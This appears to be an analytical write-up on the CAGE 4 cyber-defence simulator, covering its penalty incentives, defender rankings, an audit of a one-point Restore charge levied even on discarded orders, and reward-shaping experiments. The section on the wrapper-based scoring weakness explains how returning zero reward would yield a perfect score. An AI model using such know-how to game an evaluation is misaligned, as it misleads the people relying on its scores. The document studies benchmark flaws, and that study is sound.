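Some of the penalties are zero because of the communication policy. Users outside Operational Zone A have no valid connection to it during mission A, so blue should lose no points when they cannot reach it.

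Users inside the zone can still connect to its own servers, though, and failed connections to them also lose no points. Restoring a server that the whole zone depends on would therefore lose no more points than restoring one user's machine, because only the local work of the machine's own green agent counts. CAGE 2 had the same flaw on every machine, and CAGE 4 still has it in the most critical zone at the most critical time.

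Outside the mission, blue can lose more points by restoring a server than by restoring a user machine. If eight users tried to reach a server in Restricted Zone A while blue was restoring it in phase 1, blue would lose 24 points. Restoring a user machine there would affect only its own user, whose failed local work would lose blue at most 5 points.

The contractor network has the highest penalties in phase 1, five points for each failed access and each Impact, but these penalties drop to zero after that phase. Blue agents cannot repair machines there and could not stop red from using Impact inside the network. They can affect users' access only by opening or closing traffic at their own zones.

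The penalties for the idle restricted zone differ between missions A and B. During mission A, the defender loses one point for each failed access or Impact in Restricted Zone B. During mission B, it loses three points for each of the same events in Restricted Zone A. TTCP gives no reason for the difference, which could reflect a lasting need for network A after its mission or a mistake in the table. Either way, the defender has three times as much reason to protect these services in an idle Zone A as in an idle Zone B.

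### Restoring a machine in an operational zone

Suppose blue restores a server in Operational Zone A, and the machine is unavailable for all five steps. Let $w$ be the chance that its green agent attempts local work in a given step, and $L$ the penalty for each failure. The expected loss from failed local work is:

$$5\,w\,L$$

$L$ is 10 during mission A and 1 at other times. If the user attempts local work at every step, the Restore loses 50 points during the mission and 5 outside it. If the user splits its time evenly between local work, reaching services and sleeping, the losses are 16.7 and 1.7.

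Although a Restore loses ten times as much during the mission, it does not take longer to repay itself. Suppose red has root access on this server and acts only there. The official attacker then chooses Impact half the time, and each action takes two steps, so it completes one Impact every four steps on average. This loses $L/4$ points per step, since an Impact in this zone has the same penalty as failed local work. The Restore breaks even after:

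$$\frac{5\,w\,L}{L/4} = 20\,w \text{ steps}$$

If the user's time is split evenly, a Restore makes up for the points it loses in about seven steps, both during the mission and outside it, because the size of the penalty cancels out. This calculation omits the separate point that the simulator deducts for each Restore. It also omits the harm from DegradeServices, and including that harm would reduce the number of steps.

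The timing of the repair matters much more. Blue cannot cancel an action once it has begun. If the user works at every step and blue starts the Restore two steps before mission A, blue loses 2 points before the mission and 30 during it. If blue finishes the repair before the mission starts, it loses only 5. A human administrator would also want to finish maintenance before an operation, so this is a good incentive. However, blue's basic observation includes the current mission but no step counter, according to *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2025). An agent that sees nothing else cannot tell that a mission is about to start.

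Needless repairs also become much more harmful. Each green action has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, so a zone with ten machines can produce up to one false alarm every ten steps on average. An agent that answered each one with a Restore would spend about half its time resetting clean machines. Each reset could lose up to 50 points during the zone's mission, compared with one point in CAGE 2.

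### Blocking traffic that users need

A block takes one step and has no penalty of its own. Suppose red tries to spread from the contractor network, and blue blocks all traffic between that network and a restricted zone. During the block, ten users in each direction try to cross if the policy allows it. The table shows how many points blue loses when they fail.

| Phase | Block at Restricted Zone A | Block at Restricted Zone B |
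|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 80 | 80 |
| 2A (mission A) | 0 | 10 |
| 2B (mission B) | 30 | 0 |

In phase 1, the defender loses three points for each failure to reach the restricted zone and five for each failure to reach the contractor network. In phase 2A, the policy forbids traffic between the contractor network and Restricted Zone A, so blocking it carries no penalty. The difference between 30 and 10 comes from the unequal treatment of the idle restricted zones.

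A block in phase 1 is hard to justify by the damage it prevents in that phase. Each Impact in either zone of network A loses one point, and a red agent can complete at most one Impact every two steps, so red would need at least 160 steps of uninterrupted Impacts in one zone to do 80 points of damage. The block makes more sense if it keeps red out of the operational zone until mission A begins, when each Impact there loses ten points.

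Red can also get in despite a block. Red learns the addresses of servers in other zones by gaining root access on the first server of a subnet, and a block can cut off that route. But phishing emails can give red access to a machine without any traffic from the contractor network.

The penalties therefore favour closing every connection that the policy forbids and leaving most others open. King and colleagues' entry seems to have learned a similar strategy. Four of its five agents concentrated on firewall rules, while the agent with the largest subnet used Analyse more often. The policy changes only twice per episode, so many of the agents' traffic actions may have repeated rules already in force. If so, the agents were filling idle steps with an action that carried no penalty, as the CAGE 2 winner did with Remove. We cannot tell from the share of each action whether they were doing this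 or responding to attacks.

### How action times change the incentives

In CAGE 2, every action took one step, so red needed four steps to get from knowing a machine's address to disrupting it. In CAGE 4, the same sequence takes at least nine: one for a fast scan, four for the exploit, two to escalate and two for Impact. The attack takes a little over twice as long as before, but blue's remedies slowed down more, with Remove taking three times as long and Restore five times.

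This makes repeated clean-up less attractive. If red returned to a restored machine immediately and still knew its services, it would regain root access in six steps. Blue could restore the machine each time, but users would then be without it for five of every eleven steps.

The new action times also affect the choice between Remove and Restore. Escalation takes two steps and Remove takes three, so if red escalates immediately after a break-in, Remove finishes too late. The official attacker usually gives blue more time because it picks the next machine to act on at random. If it knows ten machines, it has a one in ten chance of going straight back to the one it just entered. Remove should therefore succeed more often than in CAGE 2, where both attacker scripts normally escalated immediately. It also spares users the reset, so the case for trying it first is strong in an operational zone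 during that zone's mission.

Decoys still carry no penalty, but each takes two steps to place. A zone has between 4 and 16 machines, so placing one decoy on each takes 8 to 32 steps. The headquarters agent covers three such zones and could need up to 96 steps, nearly a fifth of the episode. The agent cannot start a repair while it is placing a decoy.

The simulator also picks the type of each decoy at random, and placement fails if a legitimate service already occupies its place. A defender can no longer favour one decoy that suits a particular machine, as several CAGE 2 entries did with Femitter. The machines also change between episodes, so a memorised list of placements would be useless.

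Red can now look for decoys with an action called DiscoverDeception, which takes two steps, misses a real decoy half the time and wrongly reports one 10% of the time. After the official attacker scans a machine's services, it has a 25% chance of choosing this action next on that machine, and so a one in eight chance of recognising a decoy with it. It is two to three times as likely to try an exploit immediately, so decoys should still stop many attacks.

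Even a report of a decoy would be weak evidence. If one machine in five had a decoy, such a report would be correct only 56% of the time. An attacker that trusted these reports would also avoid many real services, which would help blue.

### The ranking of the CAGE 4 entries

The organisers designed CAGE 4 to test how well teams of learning agents could defend an enterprise network (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, 2025). Yet entries that used hand-written rules took the first four places. King and colleagues' entry came fifth and was the best of the learned defenders.

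According to King and colleagues, the organisers concluded in their review of the competition that the random networks were the main difficulty for the other learned entries. The standard observation has 16 slots for the machines in each subnet and fills the unused ones with zeros. Behaviors tied to one slot, like those of the CAGE 2 defenders, are of little use when the slot may be empty in the next episode or hold a machine with different services. A rule such as "restore any machine with a confirmed intruder" works on every layout. King and colleagues' graph-based design also avoided the problem.

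CAGE 4 thus removed the advantage of memorising one network, which brought the ranking closer to what an operator would care about.

Singh and colleagues give other reasons why learning is difficult. The standard observation does not include earlier alerts, actions take different amounts of time, and all five blue agents receive the same reward although each protects a different part of the network. An agent may therefore lose points because of a mistake that another agent made many steps earlier. An expert writing rules by hand does not have to work out from the reward which action caused the loss.

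Singh and colleagues' own defender combines rules with learning. It has separate learned policies for investigating machines, recovering them and controlling traffic, and it stores alerts so that they remain visible. One version, H-MARL Expert, uses hand-written rules to choose among these policies and scored −129.53. A version that learned this choice too scored about −182, similar to ordinary multi-agent learning. Singh and colleagues credit the better result to recovering machines before attacks escalate. Both versions used the same learned policies to carry out each response, which suggests that the rules helped most with choosing the kind of response.

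These scores are small compared with what an ineffective defender loses. In a sample run of two episodes in TTCP (2024), a placeholder agent lost an average of 18,386 points per episode, or about 37 per step. Rice and colleagues give a leaderboard score of −193.68, a loss of about 0.4 points per step, for KEEP, a graph-based defender that is very probably King and colleagues' entry. As in CAGE 2, the mean total does not show how much of the loss came from each kind of harm, in this case Impacts and users whom blue itself interrupted.

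### Attackers with different habits

The official CAGE 4 attacker is less predictable than B-line or Meander, but it is unfocused because it picks machines at random. TTCP's documentation explains how to build variants by changing the action probabilities or making the attacker favor certain machines.

Rice and colleagues used these options to build a more aggressive attacker called Wrecker. It exploits and escalates more readily, spends more of its turns on Impact and DegradeServices, and often returns to machines where it already has root access. They ran KEEP and H-MARL Expert against it without retraining them. Losses rose about sixfold for both, from 187.32 to 1,115.65 points for KEEP and from 136.43 to 842.76 for H-MARL Expert.

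Their intermediate versions show which change did the most harm. Each row after the first uses Wrecker's action probabilities. The preference is the share of the weight in red's choice of machine that is on machines it already fully controls.

| Attacker | KEEP's mean loss |
|---|---|
| Official attacker | 187 |
| Wrecker's actions, machine chosen at random | 317 |
| 4% preference | 325 |
| 16% preference | 539 |
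| 32% preference | 773 |
| 48% preference | 928 |
| 64% preference (Wrecker) | 1,116 |

The more aggressive actions alone raised KEEP's loss by 69%. Most of the increase came from red returning to machines it already controlled. Blue loses points for every Impact, so an attacker that keeps disrupting the same server does far more damage than one that moves on to scan another machine. KEEP's competition score therefore depended partly on facing an attacker that rarely followed up its successes.

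A stealthier attacker would test a different weakness, the defender's reliance on alerts. Red can scan a machine's services in one step with a 75% chance of raising an alert, or in three steps with a 25% chance. The official attacker uses both methods equally often, so half of its scans raise an alert. If it always used the quieter method, only a quarter of its scans would raise an alert, but each would take three steps instead of an average of two. Defenders that wait for alerts would then start repairs later.

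Singh and colleagues report that their defender handled the simulator's other attackers well. They could reuse its recovery policy without retraining, but the investigation policy needed minor adjustments. This is plausible because a machine with a confirmed intruder needs the same repair whoever broke in, while the signs of an intruder depend on how the attacker behaves.

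## The unlisted Restore charge in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 deducts one point for every Restore, in addition to its penalties for disrupted users and Impacts. This charge does not appear in TTCP's published penalty tables. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit measuring how much it contributes to two defenders' scores. They also found that blue loses the point even when the simulator discards the Restore order.

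The two defenders are KEEP, King and colleagues' fifth-placed entry, and H-MARL Expert, which Singh and colleagues released after the competition. Both teams published their code and trained policies. None of the four teams that beat KEEP did so, so the audit leaves out the defenders that scored best. Rice and colleagues ran both defenders on the same 100 episodes and recorded every action the agents took, which let them compare two versions of a defender episode by episode.

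### What happens to an order

According to the README, the description file that comes with TTCP's code, an agent has to wait for its action to finish before the simulator prompts it for another. In fact the simulator takes an order for every agent at every step, and handles it as follows:

1. The program running the defender sends one order for each blue agent.
2. The simulator checks that each order is valid.
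3. If the agent is idle, the action starts. If the agent is busy, the simulator discards the order without queueing it or reporting an error.
4. For a busy agent, the simulator records a Sleep. The agent's raw observation shows that its earlier action is still in progress.
5. The simulator adds up the penalties for users and Impacts, then deducts a point for each Restore among the orders sent in step 1.

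The last step counts every order sent, when it should count only those accepted. Suppose an agent orders a Restore at step 10 and, because the alarm is still showing, repeats the order at steps 11 to 14. The simulator carries out one Restore but deducts five points. Rice and colleagues confirmed this by sending four Restores to an agent that was already running one. Blue lost four more points, although the actions carried out did not change.

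An entrant would have had trouble noticing this. Most defenders connect to the simulator through a wrapper, code that converts its observations into a form a learning algorithm can use. The wrappers that produce the standard observation described in the README leave out whether an agent is busy, and they return a single reward that includes the Restore charge. The evaluation record shows a discarded order as a Sleep and contains no rewards for individual steps.

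The charge was easier to find than the discarded orders. A comment in the code describes it as a flat penalty for a machine's downtime, so entrants could have learned of it from the source code, though not from the README. King and colleagues list a penalty of 1 for Restore in an appendix table on the CAGE environments, but their description of the CAGE 4 reward mentions only users' failures.

### How much of each score is the charge

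The table splits each defender's mean loss against the official attacker into the Restore charge and everything else. Both defenders check whether an agent is busy before sending an order, so nearly all the Restores they ordered were carried out.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per episode | 187.32 | 136.43 |
| Restores sent, at one point each | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Share of the loss | 41.4% | 27.3% |
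| Loss from everything else | 109.86 | 99.23 |

H-MARL Expert leads KEEP by 50.89 points, 40.3 of which come from sending fewer Restores. The remaining 10.6 points are less than the 14.9 points that KEEP's mean varied between runs on the same episodes. The two defenders are therefore hard to tell apart by the published penalties alone.

This split shows where the points went, but not why KEEP restores more machines. It also doesn't show what the defenders would have scored without the charge, because they might then have learned to use Restore differently.

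KEEP also made 102.6 Removes per episode, which carry no charge. At most 24.1% of them hit a machine where red was present, compared with 45.6% of its Restores. Averaged over the episode, red was present on 18.9% of the machines that blue defends, so KEEP's Removes were only slightly better aimed than random ones. The CAGE 2 winner also aimed most of its Removes at clean machines. The one-point charge may have made KEEP more selective about Restores, but a Restore also interrupts users, which alone would be a reason to be more selective.

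### Switching off the busy check

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the charge for discarded orders because their developers wrote custom code to detect busy agents. Rice and colleagues measured the effect of this check by switching it off and changing nothing else.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the check | 187.32 | 136.43 |
| Loss without the check | 286.90 | 282.41 |
| Increase | 99.58 | 145.98 |
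| Restores sent to busy agents, per episode | 102.58 | 145.98 |

Without its check, H-MARL Expert sent busy agents an order at almost every opportunity, and 145.98 of those orders per episode were Restores. The simulator discarded all of them, so the actions it carried out were identical at every step to those in the run with the check, in all 100 episodes. The network and the attack were also the same in both runs, but the loss more than doubled without the check.

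The comparison is slightly less exact for KEEP, which picks actions at random from learned probabilities, because removing the check changes how many random draws it makes and therefore which actions it takes later. Even so, the extra Restore charge was 103.45 points, enough to explain the whole increase. The rest of the score changed by 3.87 points in KEEP's favour, which is well within random variation. Against nine other attackers, the check was worth between 82 and 155 points to KEEP.

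Without the checks, the two defenders would be only 4.49 points apart, so a few lines of code around the policy can affect the ranking more than the policy does.

The reward penalises orders that do no harm, so a defender that learned to avoid them would score better without providing better protection. This differs from the usual form of specification gaming, in which the reward fails to penalise harm.

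An agent might learn to wait if it lost enough points by not waiting. Rice and colleagues tested this by training KEEP from scratch with and without the check, using four pairs of runs. Both versions have the check on during evaluation, so discarded orders do not affect the losses in the table. An update is one adjustment of the policy, based on five episodes.

| Updates | Mean loss, trained with the check | Mean loss, trained without it | Restores the second version sends to busy agents when its check is off |
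|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,210.5 | 997.7 | 260.7 |
| 200 | 718.2 | 863.7 | 187.7 |
| 400 | 457.8 | 707.6 | 152.3 |

The agents trained without the check sent fewer wasted Restores as training went on, but after 400 updates they were still losing about 150 points per episode to them. They learned faster at first, but from 200 updates on they were behind in all four pairs. The experiment doesn't show that the charge alone caused this, because with the check on, KEEP's training program also skips the steps when an agent is busy and credits any reward from those steps to the agent's next decision. Four pairs is also a small sample.

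The audit did not run any agent built on the standard observation, so nobody knows how many points the competition entries lost to discarded orders. However, a defender in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) did send such orders. The researchers put a language model in charge of one of the five blue agents, had it give a reason for each action, and left Sleep out of its options to keep it active. In one episode, 101 of its 499 decisions belonged to a group whose typical reason was to run Analyse to check on a decoy that was still being set up. As Rice and colleagues point out, the simulator discards any order sent at that point. These orders lost no points because Analyse has no penalty, but an agent that responded to delays by repeating a Restore would have lost points on each attempt.

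### A repair rule that chose better targets

The charge can also reverse a comparison between two defenders. Rice and colleagues wrote a repair rule that reads the true state of the network, which no real defender can do. Whenever red is on a machine, the rule overrides KEEP and makes the responsible agent restore that machine. When none of an agent's machines are compromised, KEEP chooses its action as usual.

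With the rule in place, 65.2% of Restores hit a machine where red was present just before the reset finished, compared with 45.6% for KEEP alone. The figure is below 100% because about a third of the Restores were still KEEP's own choices. Yet KEEP with the rule scored 332.97 points lower than KEEP alone and did better in only one episode out of 100.

This happened because the rule did not check whether agents were busy. A machine stays compromised until its reset finishes, so the rule kept repeating its order. It sent 401.8 orders per episode, of which about 73.8 ran. Rice and colleagues then ran a second version that gave orders only to idle agents. The table combines their figures to separate the charge from the other losses.

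| Defence | Restore charge | Other losses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP alone | 77.5 | 109.9 | 187.3 |
| With the repair rule, orders sent at once | 441.9 | 78.4 | 520.3 |
| With the repair rule, orders wait for idle agents | 114.4 | 78.4 | 192.8 |

The two versions of the rule carried out the same actions in every episode, so the 327.4-point difference between them comes entirely from the charge for orders that the simulator discarded.

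Once its orders waited, the rule scored 5.5 points below KEEP, a difference that could be chance. It reduced other losses by 31.4 points but used 36.9 more Restores, each of which carried a one-point charge. Each extra Restore therefore saved about 0.85 points in other losses, slightly less than the charge. The uncertainty range for the total saving is 16.4 to 46.2 points, so the extra Restores may or may not have been worthwhile on average. Under the published tables, which omit the charge, the rule would have scored clearly better than KEEP.

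The rule did better when it restored less often. Another version waited at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent. It scored 12.5 points better than KEEP when it also waited for the agent to be idle, and 12.8 points worse when it did not. Neither difference is firm, since the version that waited for idle agents beat KEEP in only 57 of 100 episodes, and the uncertainty range for the other difference includes zero.

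### Supervision under the harsher attacker

The charge matters far less against Wrecker, the more aggressive attacker that raised both defenders' losses about sixfold. KEEP and H-MARL Expert restored about as many machines as before, but Impacts and failed user actions grew so much that the charge made up only 6.6% of KEEP's losses and 4.9% of H-MARL Expert's.

But discarded orders became more harmful, because each one could be a repair the network badly needed. Rice and colleagues gave both defenders the repair rule with the 32-step gap.

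| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the rule | 1,115.65 | 842.76 |
| Loss with the rule, orders sent at once | 663.38 | 744.22 |
| Share of those orders that ran | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Loss with the rule, orders wait for idle agents | 490.72 | 427.96 |

Waiting for idle agents saved a further 172.7 points for KEEP and 316.3 for H-MARL Expert. The charge accounted for only 11.8 and 20.9 of those points, respectively, so nearly all of the benefit came from repairs that were carried out. Against the official attacker, waiting saved 25.3 points for KEEP and 27.6 for H-MARL Expert, and the charge made up about half of KEEP's savings and three-quarters of H-MARL Expert's.

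Some of the benefit comes from how the rule handles a discarded order. It treats the order as successful and leaves that agent alone for the next 32 steps. A supervisor that retried as soon as the agent was free would lose less.

Before they knew about the discarded orders, Rice and colleagues wrongly concluded from the middle rows of the table that H-MARL Expert's design was harder to supervise than KEEP's. The rule had recovered 48.7% of the loss that Wrecker added to KEEP but only 14.0% for H-MARL Expert. H-MARL Expert's agents were busy 53% of the time, compared with 38% for KEEP's, so more of the rule's orders to them were discarded. When the orders waited instead, the rule recovered 67.3% for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL Expert, and the audit could not establish that the remaining difference was real.

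A similar mistake affected the timing of repairs. Rice and colleagues compared a supervisor that issued orders as fast as it could with one that spread them out. When both waited for idle agents before sending orders, the fast supervisor did better, losing 328 points while the slower one lost 490. When they sent orders without waiting, the slower one seemed better, losing 680 points while the fast one lost 874, but only 14.6 of the fast supervisor's 77 orders per episode had run.

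Anyone who studies human supervision of CAGE 4 defenders could make the same errors. If a person clicked "restore" on a busy agent, nothing would happen, and they would get no sign of that.

### Rules with and without decoys

The audit includes one of the few direct tests of decoys in CAGE 4. Rice and colleagues replaced the learned policy with three sets of simple hand-written rules. The first inspects a machine after its first alert and restores it after the second, or as soon as it finds confirmed malware. The second does the same but, when otherwise idle, places up to three decoys on each machine. The third places one decoy on each server. All three faced Wrecker, with the repair rule supervising them.

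| Hand-written defender | Loss, orders sent at once | Loss, orders wait for idle agents |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 949.63 | 372.64 |
| One decoy on each server | Not reported | 380.56 |
| Up to three decoys on each machine | 1,193.23 | 413.37 |

With orders sent at once, decoys seemed to make the defence 243.6 points worse. Placing decoys raised the share of time the agents were busy from 18.5% to 31.7%. The supervisor sent almost the same number of Restores with and without decoys, but only 26.4 ran per episode with decoys, compared with 39.3 without. The simulator also discarded nearly three-quarters of the decoys that the defender ordered.

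That defender also sent about 74 more Restores of its own per episode, because its decoys raised more alerts. Rice and colleagues estimate that the charge for these Restores explains about 30% of the gap, so part of the apparent harm from decoys came from the scoring.

When the orders waited, the gap shrank to 40.7 points, of which only 1.6 came from the Restore charge. The defender with many decoys did better in 41 of 100 episodes, which is weak evidence that decoys hurt. The defender with one decoy per server did about as well as the one with none.

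These results don't support heavy use of decoys in CAGE 4, but the test was hard on them. The supervisor already had red's location, so decoy alerts added no information. Wrecker also spends much of its time on machines it already controls, where a decoy cannot stop it. Decoys might do better against the official attacker, or for a defender that has to find intruders itself.

### How noisy the scores are

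The official evaluation script fixes the random draws that create each network, but not the draws a defender uses to pick its actions. In the audit, those action draws accounted for 88.9% of the variation in KEEP's results between episodes. Differences between the episodes, such as network size, accounted for about a ninth. The share from action draws falls to 72% without the five most variable episodes.

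For KEEP, a mean over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the leading entries vary as much as KEEP does, the organisers would have needed roughly 1,400 episodes per entry to distinguish first place from second, which were 4.65 points apart. Against Wrecker, the standard error rises to 32.4 points.

The charge varies much less than the rest of the score. When Rice and colleagues switched off KEEP's check, they could measure the added charge to within about 5 points, while the uncertainty on the rest of the score was about three times as large. A 100-episode evaluation can easily detect that a defender has cut 20 needless Restores, but could miss a 10-point improvement in how well it protects users.

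A defender's score also depends on how it picks its actions. KEEP's loss rose from 187 to 552 points when it always took its most probable action instead of sampling. Published scores are often reported without the selection method.

Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues continued three training runs that differed only in their random draws to 2,000 updates. The resulting defenders lost 190, 219 and 317 points, and only the first matched the released version of KEEP. A new training method that beats KEEP by 50 points in a single run may therefore have done so by luck.

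### A reward that depends on the wrapper

Appendix C of the audit lists a more basic weakness, which someone had already reported on the simulator's public issue tracker. The evaluation script adds up the rewards that the entrant's wrapper returns, rather than those the simulator calculates. In their submission guide, *CAGE Challenge 4*, the organisers invite entrants to supply their own wrapper. A wrapper that returned zero at every step would give any defender a perfect score.

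The audit reports no case of an entrant doing this, which would have broken the organisers' rule against exploiting a mechanism for an unfair advantage. It could also happen by accident, because many developers add bonuses to the reward during training, and a wrapper that still contained them at evaluation would change the official score. The leaderboard would not have revealed the change, because TTCP's automated system kept only the mean reward. An agent cannot exploit this weakness through its actions in the network, so the fault lies in the scoring procedure rather than the penalties.

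The Restore charge also depends on how a defender connects to the simulator. The simulator deducts the charge when an outside program sends the blue agents' orders, but not when it runs those agents internally. Two defenders could therefore restore the same machines at the same times and receive different scores.

Rice and colleagues suspect that this has affected at least one published comparison. A 2026 defender called HC-MARL has a reported mean score of −146.2, but the paper's table of actions shows about 232 Restores per episode. If each had lost the defender a point, the Restores alone would have brought the score down to about −232. Either the reported score leaves out the charge, or the defender used Restore far less often in the runs that produced the score. Rice and colleagues did not determine which, and had not asked the HC-MARL team.

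### The case for charging for downtime

A charge for Restore is defensible in principle. The objection is that it counts downtime twice, because the penalties for failed user actions already include it.

Under the published tables, a Restore loses no points if the machine's user is inactive and nobody else needs the machine. A flat charge could represent the staff time and evidence lost in a real reset, whether or not anyone is using the machine. It could also partly make up for the missing penalty on failed connections in an operational zone during its own mission.

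If the charge is meant to represent downtime, as the comment in the code suggests, a flat amount is a poor fit because downtime does more harm during the mission than outside it. If a server's user attempts local work a third of the time, restoring the server in an operational zone outside the mission loses about 1.7 points in failed work, while restoring it during the mission loses 16.7. The charge adds 60% to the first figure and 6% to the second.

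It also changes how long a Restore takes to repay itself. With $w$ as the chance of local work in a given step, $L$ as the penalty when it fails, and one Impact every four steps, the break-even time rises from $20\,w$ steps to:

$$\frac{5\,w\,L + 1}{L/4} = 20\,w + \frac{4}{L} \text{ steps}$$

For the same server, this is still about seven steps during the mission, when $L$ is 10, but nearly eleven outside it, when $L$ is 1. A defender therefore has a reason to tolerate intruders for longer outside the mission. That may be a mistake in the planning phase, since red could use the time to prepare for the mission.

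None of these arguments supports charging for a discarded Restore, which takes no machine out of service and uses no staff time. The charge might discourage agents from sending pointless orders, but no other kind of discarded order carries a charge.

Rice and colleagues recommend deducting the point only for orders that the simulator accepts, and listing the charge in the README. They also want the standard observation to show when an agent is busy, and the simulator to reject an order to a busy agent with an error. With the error alone, a rejected Restore could still lose a point, because the simulator penalizes invalid orders as if they were valid, according to another report on the issue tracker.

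### Why the maintainers left the code alone

The maintainers knew about parts of the problem during the competition. In April 2024, a participant asked on the issue tracker about orders that arrive while an agent is busy. The challenge lead replied that the simulator ignores them, and the maintainers closed the report because this was the intended behaviour.

A second report noted that the simulator did not track the Restore charge for agents that it runs itself. The maintainers closed the report on 1 May 2024, nine days before the competition phase ended. They wrote that they would update the documentation but probably leave the code unchanged, because changing it would make it impossible to compare agents after the challenge. The October 2025 version of the README, which Rice and colleagues examined, still did not list the charge.

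Keeping the code stable was reasonable in the last days of a competition. The organisers had promised entrants an unchanging simulator while they trained their agents, and a new reward would have disadvantaged those who had finished early. Neither reply addressed the charge for discarded orders, which nobody had reported before the audit.

The same reasoning is weaker for a correction made now. If the simulator charged only for the Restores it accepts, the scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert would stay the same, because both already wait for their agents to finish. Only defenders that send Restores to busy agents would gain one point for each Restore that never ran.

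## Experiments that changed the reward or added other measures

Only the organisers can remove the penalty for discarded Restores from the CAGE 4 score, but anyone can change the reward a defender learns from. Several groups have done so, mostly on CAGE 2. Others kept the reward and reported additional measures alongside the score.

### Rescaled penalties, bonuses and curiosity

*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* tested whether the winning CAGE 2 agent would learn better from an altered reward. At each step, the modified simulator returned both the altered reward, which the agent learned from, and the original reward, which the researchers used to score it. For each combination of alteration and attacker, they trained 15 agents for 75,000 episodes, then evaluated them over 1,000 episodes of each length. The table gives mean losses over 100 steps under the original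 penalties.

| Reward used in training | Loss to B-line | Loss to Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.99 | 17.00 |
| Every penalty divided by 10 | 15.95 | 43.70 |
| Every penalty multiplied by 10 | 16.13 | 17.24 |
| Penalties of 1 and 10 multiplied by 10, penalty of 0.1 unchanged | 15.68 | 42.21 |
| Bonus of 0.1 on steps that would otherwise score zero | 15.46 | 17.01 |
| Bonus of 1 on those steps | 15.85 | 17.21 |
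| Original plus a curiosity bonus | 18.13 | 18.97 |

Dividing every penalty by ten does not change which policy is best, because the penalties keep their relative sizes. But agents trained this way lost more than twice as much against Meander as those trained with the original penalties, which the paper attributes to a weaker learning signal.

Their extra losses were steady. After step 30 they lost about half a point per step to Meander, compared with 0.16 for agents trained on the original reward, and their totals varied little between episodes. Occasional large losses on the operational server would have made the totals vary much more. Losing half a point per step could mean that the agents used Restore every second step, or that red controlled a server half the time.

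The uneven rescaling changed the goal. If it also applied to the Restore penalty, as the paper's list of values implies, restoring a user machine lost 10 points and saved 0.1 per step, so the points it saved directly could not make up for the penalty within a 100-step episode. That might explain the poor result against Meander, which works through all the user machines. But dividing every penalty by ten kept the original ratio between these two values and did just as much harm, so the ratio may have had little to do with the poor result.

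The bonuses altered the exchange rate too, although they left every penalty as it was. Suppose red holds one user machine, the rest of the network is clean, and $k$ steps remain, counting the current one. With a bonus of $g$ for each step that would otherwise score zero, restoring the machine is better than leaving it if

$$-1 + (k-1)\,g > -0.1\,k, \quad\text{or}\quad k > \frac{1+g}{0.1+g}$$

Without a bonus, a Restore breaks even after ten steps. A bonus of 0.1 reduces this to 5.5 steps, and a bonus of 1 to fewer than two. The bonuses barely changed the scores, perhaps because cleaning user machines was already worthwhile to protect the servers.

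The paper also concludes that the bonuses did not lead agents to avoid inspecting machines that might be compromised. Agents never had an incentive to do so, because the simulator calculates the reward from red's true access, whether or not blue has detected it.

The researchers implemented curiosity by adding a second network that predicted what the blue agent would observe after each action, and they gave the agent a bonus when the prediction was wrong. The bonus made the results worse on average and nearly doubled their spread against B-line.

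All of these experiments used the original CAGE 2 score to evaluate agents, so they could show which rewards help an agent raise that score, but not whether the score rewards good defence. The same three researchers later called their results inconclusive, partly for this reason.

### Sparse and dense rewards

In their next study, Bates and colleagues compared dense rewards, which combine many engineered penalties and incentives for network states and actions, with sparse ones, which give a signal only in a few states tied to the goal. The CAGE 2 reward is dense in this sense, though the 2023 paper had called it sparse because many steps return zero. In *Less is more?*, Hicks (2025) had already compared two sparse rewards with a dense one in a single simulator, and found that a bonus for an uncompromised network produced better defenders.

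The larger study used two simulators. Yawning Titan represents a network as a line of 2 to 50 machines. Its attacker starts at a fixed point, attacks on 90% of steps and never fails. Blue can scan the network, restore a machine or, in the extended version, place a decoy. The other simulator was MiniCAGE, the corrected and simplified version of CAGE 2, with B-line as the attacker.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
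|---|---|---|
| Clean bonus (sparse) | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and red is still in the user subnet |
| Disaster penalty (sparse) | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if red disrupts the operational server |
| Bonus and penalty (sparse) | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Per-machine penalty (dense) | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
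| Engineered reward (dense) | The same, with −0.5 for a Restore and −0.25 for a decoy | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and setting and evaluated each over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They used PPO and repeated the experiments with DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action. In Yawning Titan they also varied whether red moved first, blue moved first, or the order alternated, which sometimes gave red two moves in a row.

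Agents trained on different rewards need a common yardstick, and total reward cannot provide one. Bates and colleagues therefore counted compromised machines twice in each step, once between the two sides' moves and once at the end, and took the larger number:

$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

If red holds three machines mid-step and blue clears one before the step ends, the score is still 3, so it includes brief intrusions that the CAGE 2 reward does not count. Lower scores are better. The table gives means for the PPO agents, with decoys available.

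| Reward | Yawning Titan, all settings | 50 machines, red first | 50 machines, alternating order | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bonus | 2.69 | 0.90 | 26.98 | 1.29 |
| Bonus and penalty | 2.00 | 0.90 | 18.04 | 1.35 |
| Disaster penalty | 10.29 | 22.84 | 33.10 | 2.77 |
| Per-machine penalty | 6.29 | 12.53 | 32.39 | – |
| Engineered reward | 6.21 | 10.05 | 31.44 | 1.41 |

When red moves first, the best possible result is 0.90, because red takes a machine on 90% of steps and blue can only undo it. On 50 machines, all 25 agents trained on the clean bonus reached 0.90, and none of the agents trained on either dense reward did.

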